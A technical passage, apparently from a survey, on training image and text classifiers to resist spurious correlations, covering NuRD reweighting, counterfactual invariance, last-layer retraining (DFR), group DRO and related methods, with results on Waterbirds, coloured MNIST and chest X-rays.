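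If an adversary like the one in CAI succeeds completely, the prediction is independent of colour, so the network predicts "1" for the same share q of green images as of red ones. Since the target is 1 for 90% of green images and 10% of red ones, the error rate is at least |0.9 − q| on green images and at least |q − 0.1| on red ones. The two error rates add up to at least 0.8 for any q.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a classifier's prediction is independent of which of two groups an example belongs to, the two groups' error rates sum to at least the difference between their shares of positive targets. They had groups of people in mind, such as men and women applying for a loan, but the proof also applies to red and green digits. If the two colours are equally common, the average error is at least 0.4, so training accuracy is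 at most 60%.

Shape alone gives 75% accuracy. This can exceed the limit because shape is not independent of colour. Both follow the target, so 70% of the green images show a one, against 30% of the red images. To make the predictions independent of colour, the penalty would make the network use colour, which it was meant to ignore, to give different answers for the same shape. If the network has only shape and colour to go on, it can then reach at most about 56% accuracy.

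### Reweighting the training data

Puli and colleagues' family of distributions, p(y) · p_D(n|y) · p(x|n,y), offers a way out. Its members differ only in the middle factor, the relation of nuisance to target. In one member, the nuisance-randomised distribution, there is no such relation:

p⊥(y, n, x) = p(y) · p_tr(n) · p(x|n, y)

Here p_tr(n) is the frequency of each nuisance value in the training data. Under p⊥, a cow is as likely as a penguin to stand on grass. The share of positive targets is the same for every nuisance value, so Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on the errors falls to zero.

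Nobody has to collect new photographs to train on p⊥. It is enough to multiply the loss on each training example by

w = p(y) / p_tr(y|n)

The training distribution is p_tr(n) · p_tr(y|n) · p(x|n,y), and multiplying by w replaces the middle factor with p(y). For the coloured digits, an image that follows the correlation gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and an exception gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. Exceptions make up 10% of the images but half of the total weight.

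Relying so heavily on a few images makes training noisier. The standard measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average of the same precision. With these weights it is 36% of the actual number, so the 4,851 training digits give about the same precision as 1,750 equally weighted ones. If a share ρ of the images follows the correlation, and both targets and both colours are equally common, the ratio of effective to actual sample size is 4ρ(1 − ρ). This ratio falls to 19% when ρ is 95% and to 4% when ρ is 99%. If every image follows the correlation, the weights are undefined, and identifying the nuisance does not help.

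The weights are easy to compute when the nuisance is one of two colours, but a nuisance can be as complex as part of an image. In that case, Puli and colleagues train a separate network to predict the target from the nuisance alone, and use its output as p_tr(y|n). A network that memorised its training data would give every correct target a probability of 1, and all the weights would be equal. To avoid this, they split the data into five parts and compute the weights for each part with a network trained on the other four. Networks also tend to be overconfident, which distorts the weights. For example, estimating a true probability of 0.1 as 0.02 raises the weight from 5 to 25.

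They tried a second way to obtain randomised data. They trained an image generator to model p(x|n,y), drew targets and nuisances independently, and generated a new picture for each pair.

### Features that mix the target and the nuisance

Reweighting is enough if each feature depends on the target or the nuisance, but not both. After reweighting, the nuisance no longer predicts the target, so a network gains nothing from features that depend only on the nuisance. But some features can depend on both, such as the brightness of a spot on an X-ray, which depends on the tissue and the machine's settings.

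Puli and colleagues study this in a synthetic dataset with two input features:

- x₁ = y − n + noise with variance 9
- x₂ = y + n + noise with variance 0.01

The target y is 0 or 1, and the nuisance n has mean a(2y − 1) and variance 1. In the training data a is 0.5, so n tends to increase with y, and in the test data a is −0.9, so n tends to decrease with y. Adding x₁ and x₂ cancels the nuisance and leaves 2y plus noise. But the sum contains all the noise in x₁, so a classifier can do better on the reweighted data by relying mostly on x₂, even though its predictions then depend partly on n.

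On the reweighted data, the best linear classifier gives x₂ about 4.6 times as much weight as x₁, and its score is proportional to roughly 14y + 9n plus noise. In the test data, the average of n drops by 1.8 as the target y goes from 0 to 1, so 9n drops by about 16, which outweighs the rise of 14 from y. The classifier is right about 71% of the time on the reweighted data but would be right only about 46% of the time on the test data.

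Such a mixture has a recognisable sign. If someone knows x₂ and then also learns n, they can subtract it and find y almost exactly. If they know x₁ + x₂, learning n does not help. Puli and colleagues therefore require that, under p⊥, the nuisance adds nothing about the target once the representation is known:

I⊥(y; n | z) = 0

They call a representation z that meets this condition uncorrelating. The condition is weaker than invariance, because z may carry information about n as long as n doesn't help predict the target once z is known.

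### The best representation for every relation

For an uncorrelating z, the prediction can be written as

p⊥(y|z) = p(y) p(z|y,n) / Σ p(y′) p(z|y′,n)

where the sum runs over all values y′ of the target, and the result is the same for every n. Both p(y) and p(z|y,n) are the same in every member of the family, so the prediction never depends on a relation that can change. Puli and colleagues prove that, measured by the log-probability it gives to the right answer, it is at least as good on every member as guessing from p(y). Ordinary predictors have no such guarantee.

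Many representations meet the condition, including useless ones, so the next step is to find the best. Suppose that some uncorrelating z* makes all the others redundant, in the sense that for every uncorrelating z,

y is independent of z, given n and z*, under p⊥

Puli and colleagues' main theorem then has three parts:

1. On every member of the family, z* predicts at least as well as any other uncorrelating z.
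2. I⊥(y;z*) ≥ I⊥(y;z), so z* also holds the most information about the target under p⊥.
3. Any uncorrelating representation with as much information as z* predicts equally well on every member.

A picture of the animal with its background removed is an example of z*. Because the picture shows the whole animal, separately recording whether it has horns adds no information. Under the third part, a representation that records only the number of legs would also work, since that is enough to tell cows from penguins.

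This theorem makes the method practical because nobody knows in advance how the nuisance and target will be related in a given hospital or country. Maximising information about the target on a single reweighted dataset gives the best uncorrelating representation for all of these possible relations. The guarantee covers only changes in the relation between nuisance and target. If a new machine makes pneumonia itself look different, p(x|n,y) has changed and the theorem no longer applies. A change in how common pneumonia is also falls outside the family, but reweighting can correct for it if the new rate is known.

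### The objective and its critic

The obvious objective to maximise is the log-probability of the target minus λ I⊥(y;n|z). Puli and colleagues found that training on it can get stuck. A representation that records only whether there is snow satisfies the condition, because snow and the animal are independent under p⊥. Adding a little information about the animal to that representation can mix the two, and the resulting penalty can exceed the gain in prediction.

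They therefore use a stricter penalty, which also rules out a representation made of snow alone:

maximise E⊥[log p(y|z)] − λ I⊥([y,z]; n)

The penalty is zero only if the target and the representation, taken together, are independent of the nuisance. To estimate it, they train a further network, the critic, in alternation with the others:

1. The critic receives triples of target, representation and nuisance. Half are real, and in the rest the nuisance comes from another, randomly chosen training image.
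2. It learns to output c, the probability that a triple is real.
3. The average of log[c/(1 − c)] over the real triples is the estimate of the mutual information. If the critic cannot tell real from shuffled triples, c is ½ and the estimate is zero.
4. The encoder and the predictor take one step to improve the objective, and the critic trains again.

The critic resembles the adversary in CAI, but it also takes the target as input and uses reweighted data. Like the adversary, it can fall behind the encoder. Puli and colleagues train it for one or two full passes through the data for every encoder step. On photographs and X-rays, they also restart it from scratch after each encoder step to prevent overfitting.

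The stricter condition, joint independence, can exclude useful information about the target. Suppose that lighting is the nuisance, and that a feature b matches the target 90% of the time in dark pictures and 50% of the time in bright ones. A sensible predictor would weight b according to the lighting. The pair of b and lighting is uncorrelating and carries 0.27 bits about the target when dark and bright pictures are equally common. Under joint independence, z must relate to the target in the same way in both kinds of picture. The input carries no information about the target in bright pictures, so z cannot carry any in dark ones either. Puli and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that the best uncorrelating representation can be strictly better than any their final objective allows.

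### Independence conditions in related methods

Two other papers from 2021 also start from a known nuisance but arrive at different conditions. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) begin with a test that many practitioners use informally, which is to change something irrelevant in a text and see whether the prediction changes. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if its output would stay the same for every value of the nuisance, with everything else held fixed. Usually nobody can observe the same review written in another mood, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that can be checked on ordinary data, and the right condition depends on the causal structure of the problem.

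If the target causes the input, the prediction f must be independent of n among examples with the same target. This condition applies to X-rays, because pneumonia causes the shadows on them. It also lets a model use shape in Coloured MNIST, since shape and colour are unrelated among images with the same target. If the input causes the target, as when the text of a review leads readers to vote it helpful, and an outside factor links the votes to the nuisance, then f must be independent of n overall. Comparing reviews with the same number of votes would then be a mistake, because two causes of the same outcome become related once the outcome is fixed, even if they were unrelated before.

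Veitch and colleagues enforced each condition with a maximum mean discrepancy penalty while training BERT, a language model from 2018, on Amazon reviews. In one test, the model predicted a review's score, and they planted an artificial nuisance in the words "the" and "a", writing "thexxxxx" for "the" in some reviews. When they reversed the planted marks, 1.4% of predictions changed with the correct penalty, which compares reviews with the same score, and at best 2.8% changed with the other penalty. In another test, with real sentiment as the nuisance, the model predicted whether a product was listed as clothing, and they swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. The wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps than it had been with no penalty. Naming the nuisance is therefore not always enough, because a wrong assumption about cause and effect can increase the model's sensitivity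 to it.

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, study only the case where the target causes the input. They use the same weights as NuRD, then add a maximum mean discrepancy penalty that makes the representation independent of n on the reweighted data. They prove that using the penalty without the weights produces less accurate models, as Zhao and Gordon's result would suggest.

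| Method | Condition | Data |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | z independent of n | as collected |
| Veitch and colleagues, target causes input | f independent of n, given y | as collected |
| Veitch and colleagues, input causes target | f independent of n | as collected |
| Makar and colleagues | z independent of n | reweighted |
| NuRD, theory | y independent of n, given z | reweighted |
| NuRD, objective | y and z together independent of n | reweighted |

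The condition in the last row is equivalent to the one in the second row when applied to the representation. Under p⊥ the target is independent of the nuisance, so joint independence means that z is independent of n for each value of the target. This depends only on p(z|y,n), which reweighting does not change. NuRD and Veitch and colleagues' method therefore aim at the same representations for X-rays but search for them differently.

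Makar and colleagues' condition is weaker. The feature b from the lighting example satisfies it, because b is 1 half the time in both dark and bright pictures, although its relation to the target differs between them. Their theory excludes such features by assuming that some part of the input depends only on the target, can be recovered exactly, and contains all the information the input has about the target. Under that assumption, weights alone would be enough with unlimited data, and the penalty reduces noise in a finite sample. The synthetic dataset with x₁ and x₂ violates the assumption, and weights alone fail on it regardless of the number of examples.

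Makar and colleagues also tested their method on detecting pneumonia, with sex as the nuisance. They sampled chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset so that 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. In the shifted test set, half of each sex had pneumonia. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it (0.50 is chance).

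| Training | Same correlation as in training | No correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with a penalty on large weights | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Example weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Independence penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Penalty for each value of the target | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Example weights and independence penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combination does best under the shift and loses almost nothing on data like the training set. The comparison with ordinary training is unreliable. Ordinary training scored only 0.71 on data with the same correlation as the training set, with a standard error of 0.06 over five runs, though a network free to use the patient's sex should have done well there. The gain over example weights alone, from 0.69 to 0.75, is better evidence. The fourth row uses Veitch and colleagues' condition. Makar and colleagues suspect it did less well because it splits each training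 batch by target as well as by nuisance, which leaves few images in each comparison.

### Image borders as the nuisance

Sex is easy to record, but the differences between two hospitals' X-rays are not, because they can come from the machines, the departments or the way staff take the pictures. Puli and colleagues avoided listing these differences by using part of the image as the nuisance. The lungs are in the middle of a chest X-ray, so the edge shows no signs of pneumonia, but it does contain traces of the machine. They shrank each X-ray to 32 × 32 pixels and treated the outer four pixels on every side, 44% of the image, as the nuisance. For Waterbirds, they used everything outside the central 196 × 196 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph, or 23% of the image.

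Cutting off the border does not remove the nuisance, because the X-ray machine also affects the middle of the picture and the lake behind a duck continues into the centre. Models trained the ordinary way on images without a border correctly classified 39% of the X-rays and 65% of the birds in the test sets, almost the same as with the border included. NuRD instead uses the border as a proxy for the hospital or the landscape. If z is independent of the border, it is also independent of anything in the centre that the border reveals.

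This shortcut replaces annotations with the medical knowledge that pneumonia does not show at the edge of the X-ray. If the edge did contain part of the target, NuRD would treat that part as a nuisance. It would also miss a nuisance confined to the centre. The exact width of the border mattered little for the bird images, where doubling it lowered the result from 83% to 81%.

Many other methods are unsuitable for a nuisance of this kind. Group DRO requires dividing the images into groups by border, but no two borders are identical, so each group would contain a single image. Treating nuisance values as environments for IRM fails even when the nuisance is colour, because a network can learn one rule for red images and another for green ones.

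### Results on four datasets

Puli and colleagues set up each experiment so that a network relying on the nuisance would do badly at test time. For Waterbirds they replaced the standard split with one where 90% of each type of bird appeared on the matching background in training, but only 10% did in the test set. For pneumonia they combined CheXpert with a second hospital dataset, MIMIC. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images came from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert, and they reversed these proportions in the test set. The two classes were equally common in both the bird and X-ray sets, so guessing would be right half the time.

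The table shows accuracy averaged over ten runs for ordinary training and for the reweighting version of NuRD. The training columns show accuracy on held-out images that have the same correlation as the training data. The last column gives a reference value. For the synthetic data, it comes from the best linear uncorrelating representation; for the digits, from shape alone; and for the birds, from a network trained on data without the correlation.

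| Dataset | Ordinary, training | Ordinary, test | NuRD, training | NuRD, test | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 84% | 39% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Coloured MNIST | 90% | 10% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Waterbirds | 91% | 66% | 85% | 83% | 90% |
| Pneumonia | 89% | 37% | 75% | 61% | – |

NuRD is less accurate on data like the training set but more accurate on every test set. On the digits, it reaches the best result possible without colour. The only information it was given about the nuisance was the brightest pixel in each image, which has the image's colour. Pooled images and targets lack this information, as the impossibility theorem of Lin and colleagues shows.

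If the target and the representation were jointly independent of the nuisance, NuRD's accuracy would be the same for every relation between nuisance and target. The two NuRD columns match for the digits, but on the X-rays accuracy drops from 75% to 61%. The network therefore still uses something that distinguishes the two hospitals, perhaps because the border reveals only some of their differences or because the critic missed some of the dependence.

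The 61% accuracy on pneumonia is a large improvement on ordinary training, which is wrong more often than right, but it is only 11 percentage points better than chance. Puli and colleagues write that the accuracy of both methods is too low for clinical use. They expect larger or pretrained models, more data and training on several lung conditions at once to raise it. The tiny images must also have limited the accuracy any network could reach, and the test set had only 400 of them.

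One strength of these experiments is the model selection. NuRD validates on a held-out part of the training data, reweighted in the same way as the rest, so naming the nuisance also makes it possible to build a suitable validation set.

The method is sensitive to λ, which was 1 in the main experiments. With λ at 5, some runs on the birds and the synthetic data ended with accuracy close to 50% or a large remaining penalty. Even excluding the failed runs, accuracy on the birds fell to 76%. Puli and colleagues advise choosing the largest λ at which training remains stable. When they removed the correlation from the bird photographs and gave NuRD a constant in place of the border, it scored 88% against 89% for ordinary training, so the method itself reduces accuracy only slightly.

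### Replacing the background with generated images

The version of NuRD that trains on generated images was less successful. It matched reweighting on the synthetic data, but its accuracy was 68% on Coloured MNIST and 41% at detecting pneumonia in real X-rays. Its accuracy on generated X-rays was 90%, so the classifier had learned to recognise pneumonia in generated images but not in real ones. On Waterbirds, classifiers trained on generated images did no better than chance on real photographs, and Puli and colleagues left them out of the results. They suggest that about 3,000 photographs may have been too few to train the generator.

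Image generators trained on far larger collections have since removed this obstacle for photographs. In July 2026, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, kept the real bird and generated only its surroundings:

1. A detection model finds the bird, and a segmentation model traces its outline.
2. A diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, repaints everything outside the outline. It does so four times, from written descriptions of an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest.
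3. The original bird goes back on top, and a filter discards any picture in which the detection model no longer finds it.
4. An encoder learns to give two versions of the same bird similar representations, and to separate them from other birds.
5. The encoder and a new classifier then train with group DRO, starting with two passes in which all groups count equally.

The full method had a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training. This result is not comparable with NuRD's 83%. Yadav and colleagues used the standard split, which has balanced validation and test sets, and gave the method background annotations for training and validation. NuRD had neither a balanced validation set nor background annotations, and its 83% is the average accuracy on a test set in which 90% of the birds were on the wrong background. The two methods also used different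 networks.

In Yadav and colleagues' own comparison, the generated backgrounds add little on Waterbirds. The full method scored 92.5%, compared with 91.6% for group DRO without generated images and 92.3% for a method that retrains only the last layer. Leaving out step 4, so that the new pictures served only as extra training data, lowered accuracy to 89.6%. Using the same learning rate in all layers lowered it further, to 85.8%, so a routine training choice affected accuracy more than the paired backgrounds did. The benefit is clearer on MetaShift, where the training set shows cats indoors and dogs outdoors, and the test set shows both on shelves. There the method scored 81.7%, compared with 67.1% for group DRO and 78.3% for the best of the other methods.

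Language models can make similar edits to text. Veitch and colleagues noted in 2021 that altered versions of a text are hard to obtain for many real problems. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) obtains them by prompting a language model to change only the parts of a text that express the nuisance. In its example, a classifier identifies a person's occupation from a biography, the nuisance is gender, and the language model edits names and pronouns. It makes these edits when the classifier is in use. Someone must still specify the nuisance and its possible values.

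Edits like these work when the nuisance is confined to one part of the input, such as the pixels around a bird or the pronouns in a biography. An X-ray machine affects every pixel, including those that show the lungs, so editing one part of the image can't remove its effect. Reweighting by the border remains useful for such a nuisance, even though image generators have improved.

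## Birds on backgrounds and retraining only the last layer

NuRD trains a whole network so that its representation does not depend on the nuisance. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that this is often unnecessary, because a network with ordinary training usually learns to recognise both the bird and the background, and its mistakes come from how much weight its last layer gives each. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), retrains only the last layer and leaves the representation unchanged.

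### Refitting the last layer

DFR takes five steps.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training data. This step uses no nuisance annotations.
2. Freeze the network and discard its last layer. What remains of a ResNet-50 turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers.
3. Assemble a small set of images in which every combination of target and nuisance is equally common. Kirichenko and colleagues take it from the validation set, keeping every image of the rarest combination and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
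4. Fit a new last layer to this set by logistic regression, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random samples, and average the weights.

A simplified example shows how much retraining the last layer alone can change a network's predictions. Suppose the representation holds two numbers. One gives the type of bird correctly in 90% of images, and the other gives the background, which matches the type of bird in 95% of training images. If their errors are independent, the first gives odds of 9 to 1 and the second gives odds of 19 to 1. The network therefore follows the background whenever the two disagree, and it misclassifies every waterbird on land. In the balanced set, the background matches the bird only half the time, so its odds are 1 to 1 and retraining on that set reduces its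 weight to zero. The retrained last layer uses the same two numbers but classifies 90% of waterbirds on land correctly.

The standard comparison is with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method for which Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst combination of target and nuisance, instead of the average loss, by giving more weight during training to combinations whose loss is currently high. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

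| Method | Nuisance annotations | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 74.9% (98.1%) | 46.9% (95.3%) |
| JTT | validation set, for tuning | 86.7% (93.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) |
| Group DRO | training and validation sets | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| DFR | validation set, for tuning and fitting | 92.9% (94.2%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |

DFR matches group DRO without group annotations for the training set. It uses the same annotated images as JTT but does better because it fits weights to them, while JTT only uses them to choose hyperparameters. The average accuracies fall because they are weighted by group proportions in the training set, where the background helps predict the label.

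DFR does less well on MultiNLI, where it raises worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7%, three points below group DRO. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the nuisance factor is the presence of negation words such as "never".

Results depend heavily on how the last layer is fitted. On Waterbirds, each fit uses about 500 images to set 2,048 weights, and removing the penalty on the weights lowers the result from 92.9% to 87.7%. The balanced images should also be new to the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew them from the training set, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 80.7%. It rose to 89.0% when they kept the blond men out of the first stage of training and used them only to fit the last layer. A network represents images it has trained on differently from new ones, so a last layer fitted to training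 images works less well on new images.

### Whether ordinary training learns the real feature

Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds that differed in the share of birds on their usual background. To measure what the networks had learned about the birds, they tested each one on the same birds against plain grey. Both result columns show worst-group accuracy.

| Birds on usual background in training | Test with backgrounds | Test on plain grey |
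|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Without a background to mislead it, each network recognises birds about equally well, even if its training set contained no exceptions at all.

The reverse task, with the background as the target and the bird as the nuisance, gives similar results. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% at the 95% share and 93.1% when the birds were removed. The correlation therefore does harm in both directions on Waterbirds, whereas it did serious harm in only one direction on Nam and colleagues' coloured digits. This makes Waterbirds a doubtful example of a nuisance that networks learn first.

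These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned little from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained small networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half shows a zero or a one. The bottom half, which determines the target, shows a seven or a nine in one version, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third. When the top half also predicted the target perfectly in training, the networks scored 0% on test images whose halves disagreed. But a logistic regression fitted to the networks' representations of a balanced set of images could tell sevens from nines with 99% accuracy.

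A control experiment limits what we can conclude from this. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on only the top half of the images, so these networks could not have learned anything about the bottom half. The same kind of classifier, fitted to their representations, reached 92.5% on sevens and nines, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles. With a perfect correlation, only the network trained on sevens and nines clearly beat its control. The networks trained on clothing and vehicles may have learned nothing about the real feature, even though a classifier could still recover some of it from their representations. When 1% or 5% of training images broke the correlation, the networks beat the control in all three versions.

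Coloured digits show the same dependence on exceptions. Kirichenko and colleagues group the digits into five classes, each with its own usual colour, and flip no labels. A network trained without the correlation between colour and class has a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%.

| Digits in usual colour | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
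| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

The 77.3% is far above the 20% expected from guessing, but it does not prove that the network learned to recognise shapes. Tschannen and colleagues' linear classifier could identify most digits from raw pixels, so training may only have preserved shape information that was already there.

### Where group DRO's advantage comes from

If ordinary training already provides good features, a method that retrains the whole network may be improving only its last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by refitting the last layers of networks trained with group DRO. Before refitting, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After refitting, it was 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six datasets, including satellite images, chest X-rays and text,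 no robust training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had a refitted last layer.

Two further results support this explanation. Refitting did not improve the best group DRO networks on most datasets, so their last layers were already close to optimal. Group DRO networks that had trained for too long did poorly, but refitting restored much of their accuracy, so the extra training had mostly damaged the last layer and left the features usable.

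The representation that gives these results is far from invariant to the background. On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues also trained a last layer to predict the background, with a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%. The goal of DSF was to reduce probe accuracy to chance, but a classifier can evidently ignore a nuisance factor that is still easy to predict from the representation.

More recent comparisons mostly agree. Yadav and colleagues (2026) found that DFR beats group DRO by 72.8% to 67.1% on MetaShift, the dataset of cats indoors and dogs outdoors. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) used five methods to fit last layers to frozen features. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% with the ordinary loss, while the robust methods averaged between 63% and 95%, after excluding 33 especially low-scoring runs out of 200.

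In the same paper, group DRO scored 65.4% on Waterbirds when applied only to the last layer of a ResNet-50, compared with a published 91.4% when applied to the whole network. The two results are not directly comparable, because the last-layer experiment used features from a deliberately simple training procedure and the test images differed, but they suggest that a good last layer cannot fully compensate for weak features.

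### The balanced set as a nuisance annotation

DFR needs no nuisance annotations in its first stage, but its balanced set contains the same kind of information. In the pooled coloured digits described earlier, shape and colour both predict the target. If a researcher balances the images by target and colour, colour no longer predicts the target, so the new last layer relies on shape. Balancing them by target and shape makes it rely on colour, even though the network, its features and the original images are the same. The researcher therefore specifies the nuisance by choosing what to balance, just as they do by choosing the weights in NuRD, which reached 83% on its own split of Waterbirds.

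The set is small but can take work to assemble. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men, so each fit uses 728 faces, while group DRO needs annotations for 162,770 training faces. However, someone who knew only the hair colours would have to check the gender of 3,056 blond people to find those 182 men.

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) seemed to remove this requirement. It reported that refitting the last layer helped even if the new images were balanced only by target, or not balanced by group at all. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues tried to explain why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). They first suspected that training moves the representations of all the images in a class towards one point, and that new images lead to a better boundary because their representations are more spread out. Their measurements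 did not support this.

They then varied the ratio of exceptions to ordinary images from 0.05 to 1, separately for the first stage and for the refitting, keeping the amount of data constant. Refitting tended to help only when its images were better balanced than the training images, and it lowered accuracy when they were less balanced. The earlier gain on Waterbirds had come from refitting on half of the validation set, which is much better balanced than the training set. On other datasets, refitting corrected the effects of a poor class-balancing method used to train the first network.

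Hill and colleagues explain automatic feature reweighting (AFR), a method from 2023, in a similar way. AFR refits the last layer on held-out images with the same correlation as the training set, but weights each image in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the first network gave to the right answer. With γ at 4, an image with p = 0.05 gets 43 times the weight of one with p = 0.99. If the first network relies on the background, the images with low p are mostly birds on unusual backgrounds, so the weights bring the groups closer to balance. AFR doesn't need the annotations, but it assumes, like Learning from Failure, that the nuisance can be identified from the network's errors.

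### When the real feature is noisier than the nuisance

Waterbirds favours DFR because the type of bird always matches the target, while the background matches it 95% of the time. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) shows that ordinary training can damage the real feature if it is noisier than the spurious one.

They analyse a linear network with one hidden layer, for which the main idea fits in a few lines. Let s be the real feature and u the spurious one:

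- The target is y = s + noise with variance η_c².
- In training, u = y + noise with variance η_s².
- In the test data, u is only noise with variance η_s².

The best prediction in training is αs + (1 − α)u, where

α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

The noisier a feature is, the less weight it gets. Suppose that the representation keeps only this mixture. To recover s in the test data, a new last layer must multiply the mixture by 1/α, which also multiplies the noise from u. The resulting squared error is

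1 + η_c²/η_s²

times the smallest error possible. If the variances are 1 for the real feature and 4 for the spurious one, α is 0.8 and the error is 1.25 times the minimum. If they are the other way round, α is 0.2 and the error is five times the minimum, unless the last layer multiplies by less and loses part of s instead.

Ye and colleagues prove that, with enough training, the error after refitting is at most this factor whenever η_c is smaller than η_s. When η_c is larger, they prove that the error has a lower limit, which can grow with the same ratio. For DFR to work well, therefore, the real feature must be less noisy than the spurious one. Arjovsky and colleagues' Coloured MNIST doesn't meet this condition, because its shapes are noisier than its colours.

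To test the condition on photographs, they flipped some targets in the training and refitting sets but kept the test targets correct. They then compared refitting the last layer of a network trained on Waterbirds with refitting that of the same ImageNet network before that training. Training on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points with no flipped targets but lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% flipped. Training was already harmful at 6%, just above the background's 5% error rate, as the theory predicts. On stacked images of digits and photographs, the effect of training ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12.

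Freeze then Train prevents training on the targets from changing some of the features. It finds the directions in which the pretrained network's features vary most, freezes these as a quarter of the representation, and trains the rest in the ordinary way. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after refitting the last layer.

| Features | No flipped targets | 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|
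| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 87.6% |
| Freeze then Train | 94.5% | 92.4% |
| Frozen directions only | 93.2% | 93.1% |

When the targets are noisy, the frozen directions perform best without further training. The remedy therefore depends on a pretrained network that already represents birds well.

### Features that a new last layer cannot separate

Refitting can only reweight the features that a network provides. Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment on texture and shape shows this limit. When an ImageNet network was given pictures in which the two conflict, such as the outline of one object filled with the texture of another, 21.4% of its decisions matched the shape. Refitting the last layer on images without their original textures raised this to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%, but reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs more than refitting did.

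Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for the same limit in medical images, where the task was to tell malignant from benign skin lesions. Nearly half of the photographs of benign lesions show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the photographs of malignant lesions do. The balanced set had to include malignant lesions with patches, so Le and colleagues pasted patches into some photographs.

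| Lesion | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before refitting. After refitting, the worst group is benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%, so by the usual definition the gain is 13 points instead of 21.

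These figures are weak evidence about the patches. If the ordinary network had used patches to predict "benign", pasting them onto malignant lesions should have lowered its accuracy, but accuracy stayed at about 65%. The network's main problem was probably that only 12% of the training images were malignant. Refitting on equal numbers makes a classifier more likely to predict "malignant", which raises accuracy on malignant lesions and lowers it on benign ones.

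The better evidence comes from maps of the image regions that activate each number in the representation. Some numbers responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch, so DFR could remove the patch numbers by setting their weights to zero. But DFR also kept numbers that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Changing the weight on such a number can't keep the lesion and discard the patch, though combining it with other numbers might. Le and colleagues show only a few examples and acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate.

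### Whitening before fitting a linear classifier

A last layer can also favour the nuisance factor because of the scale at which the representation encodes it. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues proposed removing differences in scale before fitting the layer in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (September 2026). This method requires neither nuisance annotations nor a balanced set.

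The covariance matrix of a representation records how its numbers vary together. Its eigenvectors are directions in the representation, and each eigenvalue λ_k is the variance along one of them. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on the squared weights. In terms of the influence v_k that each direction has on the output, this penalty is

Σ v_k² / λ_k

A direction with a large variance therefore needs only a small weight to influence the prediction. If the background has a variance of 25 and the bird a variance of 1, the background can have the same influence as the bird with one-fifth of the weight, and so with one twenty-fifth of the penalty on squared weights. The large shortcut in Puli and colleagues' linear example had the same advantage. Whitening removes this advantage by rotating and rescaling the representation so that every direction has a variance of 1.

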